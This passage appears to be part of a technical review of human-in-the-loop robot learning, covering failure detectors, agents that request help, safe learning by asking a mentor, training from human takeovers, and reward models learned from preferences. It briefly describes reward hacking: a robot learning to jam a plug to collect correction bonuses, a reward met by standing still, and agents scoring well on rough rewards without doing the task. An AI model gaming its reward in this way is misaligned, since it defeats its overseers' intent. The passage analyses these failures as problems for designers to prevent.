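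Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, base the call on the whole attempt so far, rather than on a single moment. Their failure detector, FLOAT, compares the attempt with every demonstration:

1. The policy's own vision network turns each camera image, from the attempt and from the demonstrations, into a list of numbers.
2. For each demonstration n, the detector finds the cheapest way to match its images to those of the attempt. The total cost is λ_n = Σ_i Σ_j μ_ij c(i, j), where c(i, j) is the cost of matching demonstration image i to attempt image j, and μ_ij is the weight the matching gives that pair.
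3. The score λ is the smallest λ_n, which belongs to the demonstration most like the attempt.
4. If λ exceeds a threshold Λ, the robot joins a queue, and the next free operator takes over. Λ is a high percentile of the scores from earlier successful attempts.

Before the operator takes over, the robot can also return to where it was when λ was last at most a fifth of its current value, while a person puts the objects back. This helps when a mug has fallen over, for example, because even a human operator would find it hard to continue from there.

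Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier system that a person has to watch full time. Over three rounds of attempts, with retraining between them, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA started from a higher rate because of the rewinding, so its larger drop does not by itself mean that it ended with less intervention. ARMADA's success rate also improved more than four times as much as Sirius's, but the gains were noticeably smaller without rewinding. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for the gating rule. Operators no longer have to watch constantly, but people still have to restore the scene.

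A gate can also learn from people's opinions of its calls. This is the approach of AGSA, short for agent-gated shared autonomy, which Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, propose for people who are tired, inexperienced or working over a slow connection. A separate gating agent calls for help when

Q_g(s, call) > Q_g(s, do not call),

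where Q_g estimates the long-term value of each choice. After a call, the person says whether it was justified, controls the agent for a few steps, and then says whether that stretch went better than the previous one. Both answers feed into the reward that trains Q_g. Xue and colleagues reason that people judge a call more reliably afterwards than they can decide on a takeover in real time.

They tested this with students who had little or no experience of the driving simulator, and added random control delays. Each method trained for 20,000 driving steps. The table counts every step on which a person was watching or steering.

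| Who or what triggers a takeover | Steps involving a person | Success rate of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| A person watching (two methods) | 20,000 | 17% and 19% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 17,300 | 0% |
| A low estimate of task success | 12,900 | 6% |
| A network that imitates human takeovers | 9,400 | 0% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 40% |

In a survey, participants rated the concentration that AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, against 4.5 and 4.7 for the two human-gated methods, and they felt less anxious with AGSA. But its final policy averaged 5.78 collisions or road departures per test episode, compared with 3.90 for one of the human-gated methods. The results come from three runs per method. The methods also train the driving policy differently, so the gate is not the only possible cause of AGSA's higher success rate.

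### The agent asks for a particular demonstration

Taking over in the middle of an attempt is demanding, because the person has to understand the situation before they can act. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, describe a method called EARLY that requests complete demonstrations between attempts instead. It scores each attempt by how poorly the critic predicted it:

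u = average of |r_t + Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)| over all steps t.

This is close to the error that Q-learning trains a critic to reduce, and a large value suggests that the agent has not yet learned this part of the task. EARLY then works as follows:

1. The agent makes an attempt from a random starting point, trains on it and calculates u.
2. It stores the starting point and u in a list of recent attempts, 20 in the experiments.
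3. If the new u is among the highest in the list, and some of the demonstration budget remains, the agent picks the starting point with the highest u.
4. The expert demonstrates the task from that point, and the demonstration goes into the replay buffer.

In the experiments, "among the highest" meant the top 35 to 55%, depending on the task.

Eighteen people tried the method with a joystick, steering a point on a map to a fixed goal. Each also tried two other arrangements. In one, they chose where their demonstrations started. In the other, the agent stopped during an attempt and asked for help with the next few steps. Each arrangement used 60 demonstrations or the same number of steps.

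The agent reached stable success after an average of about 54,000 practice steps with EARLY, 69,000 with interruptions, and 93,000 when people chose the starting points. People spent less than half as much time with EARLY as when they chose for themselves, and 72% less than with interruptions. They also rated EARLY clearly less mentally demanding, although the other workload ratings did not differ significantly. Nine of the eighteen people had tried to spread their starting points evenly, and only four had looked for critical ones, so people may not know which examples an agent needs.

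The agent used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm when people chose the starting points, so the difference in learning speed is not entirely due to the choice of demonstrations. The task also made requests easy to fulfil because the software could put the point anywhere on the map, whereas a robot with a plug would need someone to set up the requested starting position. With EARLY, the agent requests a demonstration only after an attempt is over, so the method cannot prevent damage during that attempt.

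### Agents that are wrong and do not ask

If the agent decides when to ask for help, it may be confidently wrong and never ask. Xue and colleagues show an example from the driving simulator in which the car points in a dangerous direction, but a gate based on ensemble disagreement gives a low probability of calling for help. They explain that after a few visits to a dangerous area, the networks may agree even though the area is no safer. Similarly, if every network in an ensemble learned from demonstrations with an upright plug, they might all agree on pushing down when the plug is jammed.

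Yu and colleagues measured how often detectors catch failures when a robot hangs up a mug or pours marbles. A detector based on the policy's uncertainty about single images caught 36% of failures with the mug and 43% with the marbles. Another, which measured how far the current image was from the nearest demonstration images, caught 71% and 87%, but it also raised false alarms in more than half of the successful attempts. FLOAT caught 78% and 98%, with false alarms in 18% and 9% of successful attempts. Its average accuracy over four tasks was nearly 95%, but in this comparison it was only 80% for the mug. It can also detect failures late, because it reacts only after the attempt has moved away from the demonstrations.

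Asking more often does not necessarily solve the problem. In the driving study, the gate based on ensemble disagreement involved a person in 86.5% of steps, and the final policy still never succeeded. Human feedback on the gate helps only in part. In AGSA, people judge the calls that the gate makes, so they never directly mark the calls it missed. The only other signal is a reward model trained on stretches of human control, and Xue and colleagues found that this model generalises poorly to the learner's own actions.

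Instead of relying on an agent's confidence, a system can test what it does. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, automate most of the help itself. Their software chooses between the learning policy, a routine that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. It learns the value of each option and subtracts a cost for using either kind of help. Left to itself, the software might keep choosing a reliable helper after the policy had become good enough to manage alone. It therefore regularly makes the policy act without help for a set number of steps. The policy passes if

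progress ≥ η × the demonstrator's progress, and greatest deviation ≤ a fixed limit,

both measured along the demonstrated path, where η is the required fraction. After several passes in a row, the next test is longer. If the arm strays too far or triggers a safety stop, the next test is shorter.

A confident agent can still fail this test, because the test depends on where the arm actually went. It could still miss a mistake that leaves the arm close to the demonstrated path, such as a grip that is too weak. Across five real tasks, people had control 0.77% of the time, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, in which an operator decides when to intervene. Average success was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% under HIL-SERL. However, Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety override, and the 0.77% does not include time someone spends standing by. Their method also needs a planning program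 suited to each task, and the intervention rate doesn't include the work this takes.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If the expert fails to step in when needed, the usual result is a failed attempt. But some mistakes cause permanent damage, and then even one missed intervention is too many. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to train an agent without any such mistakes. A person checked every action before it took effect. If the action would have been catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking for the rest of training.

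Saunders and colleagues ran experiments on three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the classifier, they caused none in *Pong*, where the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, or in *Space Invaders*, where the agent had to avoid shooting its own barriers. In *Road Runner*, the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The death rate fell by a factor of 50 but did not reach zero, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged.

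Large penalties alone did not completely stop the agent from causing catastrophes either. In *Pong*, it would avoid them for a while, then forget what it had learned and have to learn it again. The classifier therefore had to stay in place permanently.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that their approach would not scale to harder games, which they estimated would require a person to watch for years. They also chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, and slowed the games down so the person had time to react. The method would be less useful where the decisive mistake happens long before the damage.

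Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent can be both safe and increasingly independent. In their model, the agent faces a situation x_t at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, so the chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

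Regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's:

R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, agent's action).

As T grows, the agent's expected total regret and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help must both go to zero. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

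To use those answers elsewhere, the agent needs similar situations to call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation:

|μ_t(x, mentor's action for x) − μ_t(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If x′ is close to x, doing in x what the mentor would do in x′ is almost as safe as asking the mentor again. The constant L sets how quickly this becomes less reliable as the distance between x and x′ grows.

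This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor goes to zero, there are always problems on which the agent's expected regret approaches 1. In these problems, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. An answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others, so it has to guess in any section where it has not asked. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess adds a 1 in 40,000 risk on average, but the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

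The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough. The positive theorem assumes local generalisation and a mentor whose policy belongs to a known class Π. The class must also meet one of two conditions:

- It has a finite VC dimension d, and the situations are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of two actions. "Brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" describes a class with dimension 1. The second requirement is that no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.
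- It has a finite Littlestone dimension d. This is a stricter measure of complexity, and it allows an adversary to choose every situation.

The algorithm then works like this:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight. If the class is infinite, use a finite set of policies that approximates it.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, whatever the situation, and reduce the weight of policies that disagree with the answer.
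3. Pick a policy, favouring those with high weights, and see which action it proposes.
4. Look through the earlier situations in which the agent asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose this same action. If none is close enough, ask the mentor and follow the answer.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The random questions in step 2 limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check in step 4 limits how dangerous each one can be. Because the random questions don't depend on the agent's confidence, they can expose a mistake it would never have asked about. This may take a while, so random questions alone would not protect an agent whose first mistake could be fatal. The distance check keeps the risk small in the meantime.

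For situations described by n numbers, the guarantees are

expected regret = O((dL/σ) T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T),

expected queries = O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) ((d/σ) log T + D^n)),

where D is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets, and σ matters only under the first condition. The theorem covers two possible actions, and Plaut and colleagues extend it to more.

This model does not represent progress on a task, so that work left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that it can. In the paper's setting, actions can permanently change which situations are reachable, and nobody resets the agent. Without help, an agent facing two untried doors, one leading to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward, cannot know which to choose. With a mentor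 and similar assumptions, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero.

The proof uses the fact that the agent never sees the payoffs. The agent's safety guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including functions that represent the chances of moving from one situation to another. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of these functions must reach situations similar to the mentor's, and so earn a similar reward.

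The follow-up also changes the rates for avoiding catastrophe. The table shows the factors that depend on T, calculated for a million steps and leaving out constants and logarithms. The comparison is rough because the two versions define regret slightly differently.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Regret factor, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Regret factor, 2025 | Queries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
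| 1 | 0.01 | 10% of steps | 0.03 | 3% of steps |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% of steps | 0.53 | 53% of steps |

When ten numbers describe each situation, the agent would still ask for help on more than half of the steps, and the regret factor has hardly fallen. A robot's camera image contains thousands of numbers. The theorems therefore show that safe independence is possible in principle, but they do not guarantee a practical benefit for such a robot unless far fewer numbers are enough to describe each situation.

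The agent must also tell how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues admit is hard. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, an agent that compared spots only by size would treat the larger one as familiar and might not ask the expert.

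## What should the agent learn from a correction?

A gating rule determines when control changes hands, but not how training should use the recording. Suppose the robot pushes down on a tilted plug for two seconds. The operator takes over, lifts the plug and shifts it to the right, and the robot then finishes alone. The operator's movements show what to do with a tilted plug. The takeover also implies that pushing down was a mistake, and the robot's final movements were presumably good enough, since the operator didn't intervene again. Training methods differ in which of these three signals they use and in what they assume about the operator.

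### Copying the correction or testing it against the reward

HG-DAgger uses only the operator's actions, as examples to copy, so the policy inherits whatever is slow or clumsy about them. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, lets reinforcement learning judge the corrections instead:

1. An operator steers the arm to record about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart, and its verdict serves as the reward.
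2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises under supervision. Steps that the operator controls go into both the demonstration buffer and the ordinary replay buffer. The robot's own steps go only into the ordinary one.
4. RLPD trains on the two buffers, with half of each batch from each.

Corrections appear in training more often than the robot's own steps, but the objective has no term for imitating them. If lifting the plug leads to insertion, the critic learns to assign lifting a high value. A move that leads to insertion sooner gets a higher value, because later rewards are discounted.

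The table shows half of the twelve tasks. Each result comes from 100 attempts, and HG-DAgger had the same number of training episodes and roughly as many interventions.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
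| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL also succeeded every time on the other six tasks, while the imitation baselines had an average success rate of 49.7% over all twelve. Corrections are impractical on two of the other six tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so the baseline for those two was plain behavioral cloning.

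In a further test, the robot received no corrections but had 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20. Success fell to 48% on the memory card and to zero on the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees.

HIL-SERL leaves the judgement to the reward, so its data doesn't record the operator's objection to a mistake. If the operator rescues a jammed plug and completes the insertion, the recording shows a jam followed by success, with no mark against what the robot did just before the rescue. The paper also warns operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the critic then overestimates values and training can become unstable.

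### Treating the takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only that objection as the reward, so nobody has to define success for the task. The robot's last step before a takeover earns −1, and every other step earns 0. The unchanged RLPD algorithm then trains on all the data.

The argument for training a policy to avoid takeovers, rather than to copy the corrections, is that people often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A policy trained to copy the driver learns emergency braking, whereas one trained to avoid takeovers should learn to stay out of such situations.

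In simulation, Luo and colleagues modelled the person as intervening with 95% probability when

Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ,

and with 5% probability otherwise. Q_ref is the person's sense of how good an action is, and δ is how much worse the robot's action may be before they object. The person's own actions can be much worse than their judgement. On a simulated walking task, an expert who could earn only about 20% of the reference score trained an RLIF policy to 103% of it, while HG-DAgger reached 12%.

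When the simulated expert intervened at random instead, RLIF scored 19% on that task, so the timing of the takeovers mattered. On a hopping task with a 15% expert, however, RLIF still scored 75% under random takeovers, against 25% for HG-DAgger, so something besides timing must have helped there. Performance also dropped when Q_ref became less accurate.

The theoretical guarantees reflect the same split between judging and doing. If V* is the best achievable expected reward, then

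V* − V(RLIF) ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ),

V* − V(DAgger) ≤ V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ).

V_exp is what the expert's own actions would earn, and V_ref is what a policy meeting the expert's standard of judgement would earn. The error rate ε measures how often the learner departs from these two policies, and γ is the discount factor. An expert who performs actions poorly but judges them well has a low V_exp and a high V_ref, and only RLIF's bound benefits from the good judgement. Both bounds assume that the expert is more likely to object to a bad action than to a good one.

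On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with 1.5 mm of tolerance in all test attempts after 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds. But the reward doesn't include the task's goal, so a robot that stood still would get the highest possible reward, zero, unless the operator also took over when nothing was happening.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies an even sparser signal, an emergency stop that doesn't require the human to supply a corrective action. The paper assumes a starting policy, typically trained by behavior cloning, that already contains some useful information about the task.

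### Treating silence as approval

Most of a supervised run passes without a takeover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, propose a method called Expert Intervention Learning that uses those stretches as well. It turns the recording into constraints on the learner's value function:

- While the robot is in control and nobody steps in, its situation and action count as good enough.
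- When the expert takes over, the situation counts as bad.
- The expert's actions during the takeover count as a near-optimal way back to a good situation.

Training fits a value function to these constraints across all the data collected so far. The learner only needs to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, not rank the acceptable ones. Spencer and colleagues argue that a policy that is optimal everywhere would require asking the expert everywhere, and that learning is fast because the policy only has to be good enough. On a track, the expert takes over when the car is near the edge, so the car learns both to stay near the middle and to recover. In driving tests, the method learned collision avoidance from scratch using a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute.

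Later methods learn more from each takeover in other ways. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model how people decide whether to intervene, so both a takeover and its absence provide evidence about the right action. They report learning a policy this way from a handful of interventions. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) predicts the situations the robot was heading into and applies the person's preference for the correction to those too. It assumes the expert always knows and performs the best correction, and its experiments were all in simulation.

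Lack of intervention is weak evidence of approval if the operator is looking away or slow to react. A robot may have been making a mistake for some time before anyone touches the controls, and those steps would be recorded as approved.

### Discounting the seconds before a takeover

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, allow for reaction time in Sirius, the system that ARMADA later set out to improve on. Sirius remains a form of behaviour cloning, but each recorded step gets a weight according to its class:

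w = P*(class) / P(class),

where P is the class's actual share of the data and P* is the share it should have in training. Interventions get a P* of one half. Demonstrations keep their actual share. The 15 robot steps before each takeover get zero, because the operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot's remaining steps make up the rest.

If the data were 10% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% steps just before a takeover and 75% other robot steps, each intervention step would have a weight of 5 and each of the other robot steps a weight of about 0.5. The jammed push would be dropped from training, so the policy would never learn to copy it, but it also wouldn't learn that pushing was wrong, as it would from RLIF's penalty.

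Success in simulation was highest when interventions made up half of the training weight, and it fell when Liu and colleagues removed the special treatment of any class of data. Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots, though the real-robot tests used one training run per method and 32 attempts. Each task had only one operator, so the two-second window may not suit other operators.

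When the memory could hold only 500 attempts out of more than 1,600 or 3,000, keeping those with the most interventions worked at least as well as keeping them all. A reinforcement-learning method given Sirius's data did much worse than Sirius. Liu and colleagues point out that the operator had rescued every attempt, so the data contained no failures for a critic to learn from. This is an extreme form of the problem that HIL-SERL's operators are told to avoid.

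### A bonus for corrected steps, and the second critic it needs

RLIF penalizes the step before a takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, which instead adds a small bonus to the task reward for each step during the takeover. The bonus encourages the policy to try the person's actions without requiring it to keep choosing them.

A single critic would spread this bonus to the mistake that led to the correction, because critics pass value back to earlier steps. Suppose a correction lasts 20 steps, each with a bonus of 0.025, and γ is 0.99. Once the policy has learned to repeat the correction, the value of the first corrected step includes about 0.46 in bonuses. The value of the step before it, the push that jammed the plug, includes about 0.45, when a completed insertion is worth only 1. The robot would learn to jam the plug to get the bonuses that follow.

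Q-OIL therefore trains two critics on different targets:

task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′),

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

Both targets take the value of the next situation from the task critic, which is trained without bonuses. A corrected step therefore gains 0.025, while the jamming push gains nothing. The policy maximises the optimistic critic's estimate and is also weakly pulled towards the corrected actions. As takeovers become rarer, bonuses make up a smaller share of the replay buffer, and the two critics converge.

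Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrate the leak on a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited and the agent got stuck, whereas with two critics, values rose steadily towards the goal. In simulated robot tasks, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 barely changed success with two critics, while success with one critic declined as the bonus grew.

They also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two-armed tasks, and compared it with a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections but gave no bonus. Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts at putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, while the comparison method always failed. At pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the comparison method in 30%, but each method had only ten attempts. Operators controlled the robot for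 18.1% of training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% without the bonus on the bottle task, and for 10.7% and 23.8% on the pouring task.

### What people do when they intervene

The bonus is deliberately mild because of what Teegavarapu and colleagues found when they studied real takeovers. Eight participants, all familiar with remote control, each supervised the simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the team trained a strong reference policy and value function and used them to score what the people and the robot did.

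Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the estimated value of the situation had levelled off or dropped. The robot's action just before a takeover was hardly worse, on average, than its actions at other times, so people seem to step in when progress stalls rather than when they see a single bad move.

The corrections were often poor. The human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. After a typical corrective action, the estimated time to the goal was 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for an action from an ordinary demonstration. In 83% of takeovers, the arm approached the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1% it moved further away.

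These scores may be somewhat harsh. If the reference policy would grasp an object from the left and the person is preparing to grasp it from the right, the person's first moves can look like errors even though the approach is sound. The final trained policies succeeded 70 to 80% of the time but preferred different actions from the people's, which Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute to different ways of solving the same task. Even when both strategies are sound, the learner faces much the same difficulty, because copying a mixture of them can produce a policy that carries out neither.

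The study also casts doubt on methods developed with simulated humans. RLIF's simulations assume that people react to one bad action at a time. On held-out data, 11% of that rule's takeover predictions were correct, only slightly better than the 8% expected from guessing at random as often as people actually took over. A rule based on the last nine steps of progress was correct 17.5% of the time, but it is still a crude model of a person.

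The choice of rule can change which method looks best. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL came first, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. The six methods ranked in the same order under the progress rule as they did with real people. The one-bad-action rule favoured HG-DAgger, and HIL-SERL did better when takeovers were random. The progress rule's agreement with real people is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to six methods and two tasks, and the same team designed the rule, the winning method and the test. RLIF's real-robot results also show that its penalty can work with a human operator on two tasks.

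How the methods compare also depends on the quality of the corrections. When the simulated expert was perfect, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest experts.

### Does the operator need to be skilled?

If trained operators beat the robot only slightly more often than not, novices might make its exploration worse. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people who watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered.

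The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, often before the robot had a chance to free itself. The area covered after their interventions did not differ significantly from what the robot covered alone (p = 0.13), and some of them made things worse. The 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators did better than the robot alone. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators (6.8) and well above the intermediates (4.2), although only 19 people answered that question. In one tunnel, where the robot rarely got into difficulty, it did better without human help.

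Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*. They ran driving-simulator experiments with 40 people and report that participants needed no particular expertise or experience for their guidance to improve training. One experiment recruited five people with a driving licence and five without, and gave none of them a practice session.

The two findings are compatible. In the tunnels, a person had one chance to help and no learning took place, so a bad decision had its full effect. In the driving study, the policy imitated a human action only to the extent that the critic rated it above the policy's own, and this influence faded as training went on. Bad steering might still cause a crash during practice, but the policy was unlikely to copy it. Steering around obstacles is also a more familiar skill than directing a robot through a tunnel.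 Groups of five are too small to rule out a moderate effect of skill, so the driving study mainly suggests that a learner can tolerate unskilled help if it checks that help against a reward.

### Using several messages at once

ReF-HIL combines most of these ideas. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, set it up as follows:

1. A separate learner trains on demonstrations and on takeovers that ended in success. It proposes a reference action for each situation and estimates that action's value.
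2. The main critic pays a penalty if it rates the reference action below this estimate, but it may rate the action higher.
3. Up to ten robot steps before each takeover must rank below the reference action.
4. A "fence" surrounds the actions that people have taken in similar situations. Inside it, the policy follows the critic freely. Outside, an action's value falls with its distance from the reference.

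The operator can also mark a situation as beyond rescue, which lowers its value directly. The table gives success rates over 60 unaided attempts per task.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
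| Route a two-branched cable | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

HIL-SERL did worse than HG-DAgger on all five tasks, although it had done better in its own paper. Training time is one likely reason. ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, whereas HIL-SERL had taken one to two and a half hours on most of its original tasks. Luo and colleagues also adapted the public HIL-SERL code to a different robot. The comparison is good evidence that ReF-HIL learns faster on this equipment, but weak evidence of how well HIL-SERL would do with more training. The reported variation is between batches of attempts with the same trained policy, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

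Removing the value guidance in steps 2 and 3 cut success on the cable task from 95% to 46.7%. Removing the fence lowered success on that task by 18.3 percentage points but raised it on the gear task from 95% to 100%, so the fence can also reduce success.

In a final test on the cable task, Luo and colleagues compared the fence alone with the fence plus a constant penalty for departing from the reference action inside it. Both versions needed less and less help at first. After about 70 minutes, the version without the penalty succeeded 90% of the time and needed no interventions, while the version with it succeeded 45% of the time and still needed a person for 11.3% of steps. Each version was run only once, but the result fits the pattern in DQfD, whose permanent imitation term may also have held the agent back.

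## What if no one can write down the reward?

Most of the methods so far depend on a clear sign of success, such as a plug being in its socket, which a person or a classifier can usually recognise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which it is unclear how to write a reward. An agent trained on a rough approximation may score well without doing what anyone wanted. The paper instead uses a reward model, a network that learns from people's judgements to predict reward while the agent practises. People must be able to recognise good behaviour, but they don't have to define the goal or perform the task themselves.

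### Turning comparisons into a reward

Christiano and colleagues found that people compare two short clips of behaviour much more consistently than they give clips absolute scores. To learn from comparisons, the reward model predicts a reward for every step and adds these up over each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

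This is the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model gives clip A's steps rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, which total 2.0, and clip B's steps rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which total 1.0. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if they choose A and 1.31 if they choose B, in which case training lowers A's rewards and raises B's. People don't score individual steps, so the network has to learn from many comparisons which observations account for their choices.

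Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the prediction, so comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward, and researchers rescale the model's output before the agent trains on it. People also sometimes press the wrong button, so the 2017 experiment and its 2018 successor both use 0.9P + 0.05 in place of P, which assumes that 10% of answers are random. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the lower one, this reduces the loss from 10 to about 3, so a single mistake has less influence.

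### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The agent practised and learned from the predicted reward, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took three to five seconds per comparison.

The team collected about 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven Atari games and 700 for most of eight simulated robot tasks, which took people between 30 minutes and five hours per task. People saw less than 1% of what the agent did. On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are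 confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, human comparisons worked better than the game's own score because people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and an agent rarely overtakes by chance. Each task had only one run with human judges.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so human feedback already cost about as much as the training.

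### Adding demonstrations: the 2018 study

Comparisons cannot help much if the agent never does anything worth choosing. An agent that wanders at random produces clips that are all about equally bad. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* also puts the information from a person making comparisons at only a few hundred bits an hour. Demonstrations convey more per minute, and they take the agent to parts of the game it would not find alone. The study combined the two as follows:

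1. An expert game tester records three to nine episodes of each game.
2. The agent trains on these demonstrations with the DQfD loss, which ranks the expert's actions above the others.
3. The agent plays, and the system picks 500 random pairs of clips from the result. Each clip is 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds.
4. An annotator marks which clip in each pair is better, or that they are equally good. The system discards pairs that the annotator cannot compare.
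5. As an option, the system pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 comparisons at no human cost.
6. The reward model trains on all the comparisons.
7. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, because the reward model can now supply the rewards that the rest of the DQfD loss needs.
8. The agent practises for 100,000 steps on the predicted reward. The annotator compares new clips from this practice, and the reward model trains again. This step repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in all.

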